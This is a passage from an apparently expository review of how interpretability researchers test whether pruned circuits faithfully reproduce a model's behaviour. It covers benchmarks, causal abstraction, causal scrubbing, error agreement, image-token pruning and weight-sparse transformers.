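MIB has since settled many of these choices for text models. Mueller and colleagues supply a fixed counterfactual for every input, use the logit difference as *m*, and evaluate circuits with counterfactual ablation. They measure circuit size so that circuits made of nodes, edges or neurons can be compared, and they keep a private test set. Each submission must include circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, because a single circuit's F depends on the size its discoverer allowed.

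They also separate two aims that researchers had been mixing: finding the components that help the model reach the right answer, and reproducing the model's behaviour, including the parts that oppose that answer. The score for the first aim is the area under the curve of F against circuit size. The score for the second is the area between that curve and the line F = 1, where a smaller area is better. In the toy model with opposing routes, keeping only the direct route would improve a method's first score, because 1.67 is high, and worsen its second, because 1.67 is 0.67 away from 1. The second score is more relevant to explaining what a model does, but accuracy after pruning is closer to the first.

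The benchmark is now more widely used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) applied the normalised score to vision-language models with counterfactual prompts, and counted a circuit as sufficient if F exceeded 0.8. But methods vary, and Arora and colleagues still use mean ablation.

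In MIB's tests, edge activation patching measures the exact effect of replacing each edge, one at a time. On the indirect-object task, the circuits it found were on average 0.02 from F = 1 across all sizes in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 away in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. The best method for Qwen was 0.01 away, and random circuits were 0.72 away. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for edge activation patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the Qwen result. They also point out that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together, as in the toy models with two routes.

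A common procedure makes scores comparable, but it can't determine what the circuit should explain. Mueller and colleagues say that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. If the counterfactual only replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to select the right name over a random one, which is easier than producing the right name. MIB is also a benchmark of component circuits in text models, and doesn't cover which attention edges to mask in a video model or what should replace them.

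### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A retained subgraph shows where a computation may take place, but not what is being computed. Causal abstraction requires an account of both. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe it as a theoretical foundation for finding understandable algorithms that faithfully simplify a network. A researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part.

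The check is called an interchange intervention. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with addition. Suppose the hypothesis is that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that it stores the carry in certain features of the residual stream. To test this for 17 + 25:

1. Run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and record those features.
2. Run it on 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, but replace the features with the recorded ones.
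3. Work out what the algorithm gives when the carry is set to 0, which is 32 instead of 42.
4. Check whether the model also answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such pairs for which the model's output matches the algorithm's. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network at 100% and an approximate one below that (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024).

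This test is hard to pass by accident because general disruption would rarely produce one particular wrong answer repeatedly. The image swap by Osaka and colleagues, which repeatedly produced the answer 32, was convincing for the same reason. Their swap replaced all the image information, whereas an interchange intervention on the bus question would replace only the information about colour. The intervention should change "red" to "blue" and leave the model's other answers about the picture unchanged.

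Real models often fall short of exact abstraction. Using a method that searches for the best-matching features in Llama 3.1 8B, Mueller and colleagues reached 65% for the carry in the best layer, but 99% for the variable that holds the chosen answer in multiple-choice science questions. The lower score may mean that the model doesn't carry the one the way people do, or that it stores the carry in a form the method couldn't find. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers must also already know which correspondences to test, and may miss the real structure if they test the wrong ones.

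### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test hypotheses about a network. Such a hypothesis implies which internal values can be swapped for values from other inputs without changing the behaviour. Causal scrubbing makes all those swaps and checks whether the behaviour changes.

If a hypothesis says that the answer depends only on the colour of the bus, then a value that supposedly carries this colour can be swapped for one from any other picture with a bus of the same colour. A value that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can be swapped for one from any picture at all. If the question's words also carry the shape of the bus, and the model needs it, the swaps will mix up the shapes and performance will fall. Pruning alone wouldn't reveal this, because the retained edges would still carry the shape.

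The strictest form of the test treats every path through the network separately. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments because networks often have too many paths for it to be practical. Even if each layer were a single unit that a path could either use or skip, a 32-layer model would have 2³² (about 4.3 billion) paths.

Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis either. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues tried causal scrubbing on artificial networks whose structure they knew. The test identified true hypotheses but also accepted some false ones. It accepted false ones when the swaps improved the network's performance on some inputs and worsened it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

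### Statistical tests and the problem of strictness

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a perfect circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence. On a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- Independence. With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's performance should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
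- Minimality. Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

They applied these to six circuits. Two were compiled with Tracr, and the others came from published studies of trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
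| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, while the other published circuits came from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the later-year circuit and about 20% from the indirect-object circuit with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model.

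They describe these tests as stringent, and a good explanation may be unable to pass them all. For example, a model may have two redundant routes, either of which can do the task. If the circuit contains only one route, the other still does the task after the circuit is knocked out, so the circuit fails the independence test. If it contains both, removing either one changes nothing, so it fails the minimality test. No choice of routes passes both tests, even though "either route is enough" would be a completely correct description. The minimality criterion of Wang and colleagues handles this case better because it checks each route after removing the other.

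The equivalence test can be too strict about small differences and too lenient about large ones. It fails a circuit that scores lower than the model by a trivial amount on 70% of inputs, but passes one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the other half.

Shi and colleagues also devised more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random ones. For sufficiency, they drew 100 random circuits and tested whether the candidate circuit matched the model better than at least 90% of them. The indirect-object and later-year circuits did, even against random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model. Each random circuit consisted of complete paths from input to output, so it could carry information. The random masks in the video experiment might not contain complete paths, which made them easier to beat. For necessity, knocking out each of the four published circuits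 did more damage than knocking out random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But for both GPT-2 circuits, knocking out the entire model with counterfactual values did less damage than knocking out the circuit. They concluded that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

Jacovi and Goldberg raise a broader objection to strict tests. They argue that an explanation loses information by definition, so researchers can always find inputs on which it departs from the model. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks or kinds of input. Interchange intervention accuracy already measures faithfulness by degree, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calls it a graded faithfulness metric.

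A pass-or-fail verdict on faithfulness is probably the wrong goal for large models. How much faithfulness is enough depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to predict the effect of an edit needs an account of any backups that would undo it, while a rough sketch of where to look for an error can leave them out. But even a graded standard has to compare the circuit with the model. Accuracy is measured by comparing each of them with an answer key, so a high score doesn't show how faithful the circuit is, even under a relaxed standard.

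## Equal accuracy and equal behaviour

Premise 2 is that a pruned model that keeps the full model's accuracy also behaves as the full model does. On TVBench, the full 7B video model scored 51.5% and the pruned version 51.2%. If the full model got right every question that the pruned model got right, then both were right on 51.2% of the questions and both wrong on 48.5%, so their results matched on 99.7%. But the pruned model could instead have succeeded mostly where the full model failed. The two scores add up to 102.7%, so the models must both have been right on at least 2.7% of the questions, but their results need not have matched on any others.

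In general, if two models have accuracies *a* and *b*, the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong lies between

|a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|

Two models with these scores and unrelated mistakes would match on about 50% of the questions. The pruned video model has the same weights as the intact one, so the real figure is probably much higher, but we can't tell from the scores by how much. Pruning may have turned 0.3% of the answers from right to wrong, or 10.3% from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right.

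The range of possible agreement narrows as accuracy rises. Two models that each score 99% must match on at least 98% of the questions, so preserved accuracy is good evidence of similar behaviour when a model rarely makes mistakes. This evidence is weakest when scores are near 50%, as on TVBench.

Two models can also choose different wrong answers to the same question. The 7B model scored 30.2% on TOMATO when intact and 29.2% when pruned, and the two versions could have gotten those scores without ever giving the same answer.

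### Finer comparisons

The simplest improvement is to compare the two models' answers question by question and report how often they agree. This needs no answer key, but it ignores how strongly each model favoured its answer. The logit difference, which circuit researchers commonly use, measures that for a pair of answers. KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the possible answers:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) ln( p(k) / q(k) )

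Here *p*(*k*) is the full model's probability for answer *k* and *q*(*k*) is the pruned model's. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows as they differ more. The table gives two invented questions, each with options A and B.

| | Full model, A / B | Pruned model, A / B | Same answer? | Logit difference, A minus B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.45 | yes | 2.20, then 0.20 | 0.293 |
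| Question 2 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | no | 0.04, then −0.04 | 0.0008 |

On the first question, pruning removes most of the model's preference for A without changing its answer. On the second, pruning barely changes the probabilities but does change the answer. A pruned model can therefore have a very low average KL divergence from the full model and still answer differently on many questions where the top options are nearly tied.

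### Circuits that lose the model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits with full models separately on the questions the full model got right and those it got wrong. Correct agreement is the share of the full model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the full model's errors where the circuit gives the same wrong answer.

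Their main test used GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, in which the model must choose between two names. The model chose wrongly on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The researchers tested the published 26-head circuit and circuits from three automatic search methods (ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning) on all 884 of these prompts and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right. The table shows the results when they replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean value. F is the normalised faithfulness score, where 1 means the circuit matches the model's average performance.

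| Circuit | Size | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

A coin toss between the two names would reproduce half of the errors. These circuits reproduce fewer because they usually give the right name when GPT-2 gives the wrong one. All three search methods looked for circuits that match the model's full output distribution, measured by KL divergence, and none of them used the right answers.

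From these figures, the hand-made circuit should be right on about 99.4% of all prompts, compared with 99.1% for the full model. The two give the same answer on about 98.8% of prompts, but only about a fifth of the circuit's mistakes are ones the model also makes. Overall agreement is high even though their mistakes mostly differ, because mistakes are so rare on this task.

The results vary with the replacement values. Using values from other prompts instead of means raises error agreement to 51.4% for the EAP-IG circuit and 40.6% for the hand-made one, but lowers the hand-made circuit's correct agreement to 91.2%. With learned constants, the hand-made circuit reproduces only 10.0% of the errors.

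Any two systems that can do a task will agree on most of its right answers, however differently they work, so shared errors are better evidence that they work alike. For the same reason, a teacher who suspects two students of copying looks for unusual mistakes they have in common. Shared errors are weaker evidence when one wrong option is tempting, because unrelated models may choose it independently.

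Errors also matter in practice, since a circuit that corrects the model's mistakes can't help an engineer find their cause.

### Rare errors and close calls

Zhang, Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits lose a model's errors only because the search examples contain so few of them. They used tasks from the MIB benchmark on three larger models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B. On a set of difficult science questions, 38.4% of the examples used to find Gemma's circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges kept 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. This gap is much smaller than in GPT-2, but a shortage of errors in the search examples can't explain it.

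They also gave errors half of the total weight in ACDC's search for the indirect-object circuit. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. At the error rate in the main test, the new circuit would match about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers per 100,000 prompts.

A more serious possibility is that the model's wrong answers tend to score only slightly higher than the next-best answer. Almost any disturbance could change an answer with such a small lead, whether it was right or wrong. So the researchers measured the gap between the model's two highest logits, called the margin, and compared each error with a correct answer that had a similar margin.

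This made a large difference in some of the bigger models. With 2% of its edges, Llama's circuit for the hard science questions kept 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it did slightly better on errors than on matched right answers. In some other cases, a gap between matched right answers and errors remained. For Gemma, it was 15 to 21 percentage points on an easier set of science questions with 5% to 20% of the model's edges.

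In GPT-2, all the gaps on the indirect-object task remained after matching. The hand-made circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers and 14.8% of the errors. The evidence that circuits specifically fail to reproduce a model's mistakes is therefore strong for this one task and mixed for the larger models, where much of the gap comes from close decisions.

A circuit can reproduce a model's errors about as well as its right answers. In one task, a small four-layer model continues the documentation of a Python function by choosing among 14 argument names, and it gets about 35% of the prompts wrong. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of those errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Its output still differed from the model's on about a third of prompts.

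A small gap can also result from poor agreement. Changing the replacement values for the hand-made circuit on this task shrank its gap from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mostly because correct agreement fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Interpreting a gap therefore requires the two percentages it is calculated from.

### Restoring the missing errors

The researchers then looked for what the hand-made indirect-object circuit had left out. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each a single attention head at one position in the sentence, and settled on 63. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 had got wrong.

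Error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%, a loss of 0.41 points. The circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its correct answers, so its overall agreement with the model hardly changed. On another 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had planned to allow.

Adding heads tends to bring any circuit closer to the full model, so they also tried random extensions of similar structure, which reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Another control left the circuit unchanged and shifted its output towards the wrong name until its correct agreement matched that of the extended circuit. This reproduced 20.4% of the errors. The chosen heads therefore supply something specific to the prompts on which GPT-2 fails.

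One example begins "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital" and continues "Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, but GPT-2 predicts Courtney. The original circuit contains heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. In the full model, information about the object (here, the bone) can weaken that steering, but the original circuit omits the heads that bring this information in.

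To test this explanation, the researchers replaced what the added heads took from the object with what they would have taken from the word "snack". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. Holding the output of the steering heads fixed removed 68 of those corrections, so the object's influence often runs through those heads. It isn't clear which property of the object matters.

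A second omitted part changes how the model represents the correct name before later heads attend to it. Restoring only that change to the later heads' keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues say that a circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour must reproduce the model's errors, because those are part of the behaviour. They don't consider this test sufficient. In one of their experiments, adding a fixed bias to each answer option raised a Qwen circuit's error agreement from 38.5% to 62.8% and also raised its correct agreement, but added none of the computation that the circuit had left out.

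The study covers component circuits in text models, so it doesn't show that the pruned video models fail to reproduce the intact models' errors. The same test would be easy to run on them, and there would be many errors to compare because the intact 7B model gets nearly half of TVBench wrong.

### How much of a score depends on the image

A vision-language model can also keep its score after losing visual information if it didn't need that information to answer. Researchers can check for this by removing the image and asking the same questions.

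*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) collected 540 images and questions from 21 existing benchmarks. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. A language model marked the answers, which adds some noise, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop. A pruned model that kept its score on these questions would almost certainly still be getting information from the image.

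In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) also tested partial removal. They gave seven open models questions from three benchmarks, including POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models.

| Benchmark | Full image | Half blacked out | Three quarters blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
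| POPE | 94–98% | 85–89% | 76–81% | 50–57% |
| A-OKVQA | 77–90% | 69–79% | 64–72% | 38–51% |
| MME | 79–92% | 71–86% | 66–81% | 50–56% |

The models' accuracy on POPE falls to about the level of guessing without the image, but removing a large part of the image has little effect on accuracy. Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on visual detail.

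The models' tolerance for missing parts of the image looks smaller when measured against their scores without an image. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 94% with the full image, 76% with three quarters of it blacked out, and 50% with no image. The full image therefore added 44 points, and the remaining quarter preserved 26 of them, or 59%. For the other models, the figure is between 59% and 67%. These shares are well above a quarter, but the loss is still substantial.

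Lan and colleagues then blacked out only the object in the question, using pictures that contained it. On POPE, the models had answered that the object was there in 93% to 99% of cases, and they still did in 67% to 94% after the change. Because a black silhouette can reveal what the object was, the researchers also covered the whole rectangle around it, and the range fell to between 44% and 84%. The rest of the scene evidently helps the models predict certain objects.

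The gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shrank in all of these tests, often without changing the answer, as happened in the first of the two invented questions. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the change.

*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks correctly without the image. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, and the figure may not apply to other benchmarks, because these specifically test whether a model relies on the image over its prior expectations.

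Ma and colleagues deal with this by first asking each model every question without the image, then dropping the questions it got right and calculating accuracy on the rest. They also measure how much the image raises the log-odds of the right answer. If the probability of the right answer is 0.25 without the image and 0.90 with it, the gain is

ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.25/0.75) = 2.20 + 1.10 = 3.30

This number can reveal a loss of visual information even if the model still gives the right answer.

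### Scores corrected for chance

A multiple-choice score also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model can work out the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest, and that guesses are right with probability *c*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*c*, which rearranges to

s = (a − c) / (1 − c)

This chance-corrected score, *s*, is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Real models also rule out some options and guess among the rest, so *s* is better treated as a rescaled accuracy than as the share of questions a model can answer.

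The chance level depends on the number of options, which varies in both benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used. For TVBench, chance is 33.3% or 31.5%. The figures may differ because the lower one, from *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, weights every task equally. For TOMATO, *TraCE* (2026) says that every question has four options, which would make chance 25%, but *The Shape of Time* (2026) shows a question with five, for which chance would be 20%. The table applies both values for each benchmark to the 7B video model's scores.

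| Benchmark and chance level | Intact | Pruned | Randomly cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVBench, 33.3% | 27.3% | 26.8% | 10.2% |
| TVBench, 31.5% | 29.2% | 28.8% | 12.6% |
| TOMATO, 25% | 6.9% | 5.6% | −2.5% |
| TOMATO, 20% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 3.9% |

On TVBench, the pruned model keeps nearly all of its advantage over guessing, whichever chance level is used. On TOMATO, the intact model scored only 5 to 10 points above chance, so the one point lost to pruning is 10% to 19% of that advantage. "Barely changed" therefore describes the raw score better than the score corrected for chance.

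The 13B model scored 27.2% on TOMATO when intact and 27.4% when pruned. If chance is 25%, a pruned model that had lost all access to the video and was guessing would have scored only about two points lower. The TOMATO result is therefore weak evidence that pruning preserved anything, and most of the evidence has to come from TVBench.

The same model's score without the image is a better baseline than chance whenever someone has measured it. A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%, but the models in the study by Lan and colleagues scored 38% to 51% without an image, presumably by using general knowledge and clues in the wording.

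### Dropping image tokens to save time

Engineers delete image tokens to make vision-language models faster, then check that accuracy holds up. This is close to the pruning experiment, because deleting a token removes every attention edge to and from it. *Each Complexity Deserves a Pruning Policy* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports removing 89% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B while keeping 96.7% of the model's original accuracy.

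A pruning method that preserves accuracy has not necessarily found the tokens the model uses. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the choice of tokens matters. They compared two pruning methods, FastV and SparseVLM, with choosing tokens at random and with pooling, which averages groups of tokens. They also reversed FastV, which normally keeps the tokens with the largest attention weights, so that it kept the ones with the smallest. The table shows how much of LLaVA-1.5-7B's original performance remained, averaged over eight benchmarks.

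| Tokens kept out of 576 | Random | Pooling | FastV | SparseVLM | FastV reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 95.0% | 96.4% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| 64 | 89.1% | 87.6% | 78.2% | 87.3% | 61.8% |

Choosing tokens at random beat both designed methods on average. Attention weights carry some information, because keeping the tokens with the smallest weights is by far the worst option. But FastV mostly keeps tokens from the bottom of the image, while a random selection covers all of it. When Wen and colleagues made FastV keep some tokens from every part of the image, it improved by 3.4 points with 144 tokens and by 9 with 64.

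Better methods can beat random choice. *What Kind of Visual Tokens Do We Need?* (2025) reports an average advantage of 8.77% for its own method. Wang, Xu and colleagues kept 96.7% with roughly 64 tokens, well above the 89.1% for random tokens, although the two studies used different sets of benchmarks. Even so, almost any evenly spread selection would have preserved most of the accuracy.

The result also depends on the task. Wen and colleagues asked the model to draw a box around a named object, and counted the box as correct if it overlapped enough with the true one. After they removed 77.8% of the image tokens, the model kept 23% of its original performance with random selection, 19% with FastV and 5% with SparseVLM. A few scattered tokens are enough for the model to recognise a dog, but apparently not to locate its edges. Testing only on the general benchmarks would have made the deleted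 tokens look unnecessary.

Even on the general benchmarks, the model may have been using the deleted tokens. Suppose someone divides the 576 tokens at random into four groups of 144 and tests the model with one group at a time. It should keep about 95% of its performance in each test. If performing nearly as well without a token meant that the model didn't use it, each test would show that the model uses only the group that was kept. Every token would then count as unused in three of the four tests, yet the model fails when all of them are removed.

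The image tokens probably contain more information than these questions require, with many of them carrying the same information. A twin-engine aircraft can fly on one engine, but it normally uses both. Tolerance to removal measures this spare capacity and doesn't reveal which parts contribute when all are available.

The same applies to the attention edges between frames that Kim and colleagues removed, except those that come too late to affect the answer. The intact model could use the other removed edges on every question, even if accuracy stays the same without them.

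## When pruning builds a new mechanism

Premise 3 is that a pruned model that behaves like the full model also computes its answers the same way. This is probably least safe to assume when an automatic search chooses what to keep, because a search that rewards the right output may combine parts of the model in ways the full model never does. Most of the evidence on this comes from component circuits in text models.

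### How Edge Pruning chooses a circuit

Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues introduced, treats the choice of edges as an optimisation problem. The model's weights stay fixed. Each component edge gets a gate *z*, a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts only the gates. If component *j* outputs y(j) on the original input and ỹ(j) on the counterfactual input, the edge carries

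z · y(j) + (1 − z) · ỹ(j)

A gate of 1 leaves the edge intact, and a gate of 0 replaces its content entirely. If a head outputs 5 for a red bus and 7 for a blue one, a gate of 0.8 passes on 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 5.4 when the bus is red. These in-between values let the optimiser calculate how a small change to each gate would affect the output, which it couldn't do if edges were only on or off.

The search then works like this:

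1. Run the full model and the gated model on a batch of examples.
2. Calculate the loss, KL(full ‖ gated) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where *s* is the share of edges removed and *t* is the target share.
3. Adjust the gates to lower the loss, and adjust λ₁ and λ₂ to keep up the pressure towards the target.
4. Raise *t* gradually from 0. Bhaskar and colleagues often set its final value slightly above 1, which is impossible to reach, because the search tends to settle a little below the target.
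5. Round every gate to 0 or 1, using a threshold that keeps the same share of edges as the average gate value.

During training, the method adds random noise to the gates and stretches their range so that many of them reach exactly 0 or 1. A second set of gates can switch off whole components. Without this second set, the search had trouble removing enough edges.

The KL term rewards a circuit for matching the full model's output rather than the correct answers. Even so, an Edge Pruning circuit in GPT-2 reproduced only 11.4% of the full model's errors.

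### The evidence for its circuits

Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two models compiled with Tracr, one that calculates the proportion of "x" characters and another that reverses a list. It recovered both known circuits exactly, which is good evidence that the search can find a real mechanism. But a compiled model contains little besides its program, so the search has far fewer spare components from which to build an alternative than it would in a trained model.

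They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which had to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". They ran one search with a plain instruction in the prompt and another with three solved examples. The table shows each circuit's accuracy with both kinds of prompt.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
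| Circuit found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Circuit found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Both circuits leave out more than 99.96% of the edges. Each gives the same answer as the full model on 90% or 91% of the expressions when run with the prompt used to find it. The circuits share 653 edges, while two random circuits of these sizes would share less than one on average. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model uses largely the same mechanism for both prompts. That seems plausible, but both searches used the same weights and nearly the same task, so they could also have built the same shortcut.

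Their most direct evidence on premise 3 comes from comparing edges in four GPT-2 circuits. They removed a circuit's edges one at a time, first from the full model and then from the circuit, and measured how far the output moved from the full model's original output. An edge's importance to the circuit increased almost linearly with its importance to the model. A few edges mattered slightly to the circuit but not at all to the model, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks.

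If the search had built its circuits mostly from parts the model doesn't use, this relation should have been weak. The comparison is less informative about what the edges do, because an edge can matter in both networks for different reasons. It also covers only edges inside the circuit, so it misses any important edge the search left out. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them. They advise checking anything learned from a circuit on the full model.

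### How a search can go wrong

In a small invented model that illustrates the problem, five heads contribute to the score for "red" minus the score for "blue". Each head's contribution averages zero over red and blue buses, so a head replaced by its mean contributes nothing.

| Heads active | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | +1 | −1 |
| D alone | +3 | −3 |
| E alone | −3 | +3 |
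| All five | +3 | −3 |

In the full model, D and E always cancel, and the answer comes from A, B and C. But a search for the smallest circuit that matches the full model's output would keep only D, which gives the same +3 and −3 as the full model. The circuit would match on every input, so testing it on held-out examples wouldn't reveal the problem.

A real search has far more parts to combine. Research on networks with random weights shows how much selection can accomplish when there is no learned computation to find. It grew out of work on the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that an untrained network contains small subnetworks that train well on their own. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) tested subnetworks without training their weights. With a simple rule for choosing which weights to keep, untrained networks classified 80% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 10%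 for guessing. The paper called these selections "supermasks".

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, left a network's weights at their random starting values. They trained only a score for each weight and kept the 30% with the highest scores in each layer. In Wide ResNet-50, the 20.6 million weights they kept reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. ResNet-34, a network of about that size with weights trained in the usual way, had the same accuracy.

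Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each has a tiny probability *q* of working well, and there are *S* of them, then the probability that none works is roughly

(1 − q)^S

which approaches zero as *S* grows. In their tests on smaller images, the method worked best when it kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range where there are the most subnetworks to choose from.

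*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) extended the idea to machine translation, and *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used separate masks on fixed random weights to learn thousands of tasks in sequence. If the same random weights can perform many tasks under different masks, the masks must supply most of what is specific to each task.

These results prove that selection can build a mechanism, but not that it normally does so in a trained model. The random networks needed millions of retained weights, whereas the CodeLlama circuits have about a thousand edges. A trained model also contains useful parts, and keeping them in their usual roles will often be the easiest way for a search to produce a small circuit.

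### Circuits in weight-sparse models

One response is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The nodes in these circuits are much smaller than whole heads or MLPs. A node might be a single neuron or one channel of a head's query, key or value. As in Edge Pruning, an optimiser chooses what to keep, but it balances the circuit's size against its error on the task rather than against the distance between its output and the full model's. They set each removed node to its mean value.

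Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar overall performance. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP detects quotation marks and whether they are single or double, and a later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

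One of their results supports premise 3 more strongly than a sufficiency test could. In another task, the model must close a nested list with two brackets instead of one. The circuit counts open brackets by averaging a signal over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The unpruned model did fail on long lists, and its failures correlated with the strength of that signal. If the search had merely assembled the circuit, a prediction based on it would be unlikely to reveal a new weakness in the full model.

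They don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. The circuits held up much worse when the removed nodes were replaced with values from other inputs, as causal scrubbing requires, than when they were replaced with means. They also rescaled and shifted the circuits' final scores after pruning, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

### A replication with a nonsense task

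Another researcher repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories in the style of children's books. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one, and on the third only some of them did. The circuits also looked interpretable, but further tests showed that several of them didn't match what the full models were doing.

In the pronoun task, the model reads a phrase such as "when Rita went home," and has to continue it with "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes could do this well. The researcher changed the target words so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would have learned this rule from ordinary stories, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy.

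The model probably already distinguished male from female names, but the search still had to connect that distinction to two arbitrary words. A small circuit with high accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that the full model performs the task, let alone in the same way.

The nonsense circuit needed about three times as many nodes as the real one, so size carries some information. A useful control would be to run the same search on scrambled answers and report the size of the circuit it finds. If the circuit for the real task were no smaller than the scrambled one, there would be little reason to think the search had found an existing mechanism.

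The researcher also compared the circuits' internal computations with those of the full model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly to the name when the model predicts the pronoun. The circuit kept no query or key nodes for this head, so its attention was spread evenly over all the earlier words. But it kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole phrase still passed on the gender of the name. Studying only the circuit would therefore not reveal how the full model finds the name.

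Some nodes had different roles after pruning. One became active for female names in the circuit but for male names in the full model. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but its activity at the end of a sentence didn't predict this in the full model. The search left the nodes' weights unchanged but removed many of their inputs, so the nodes produced different values. The importance comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues could miss a change like this, because the node might matter in both networks.

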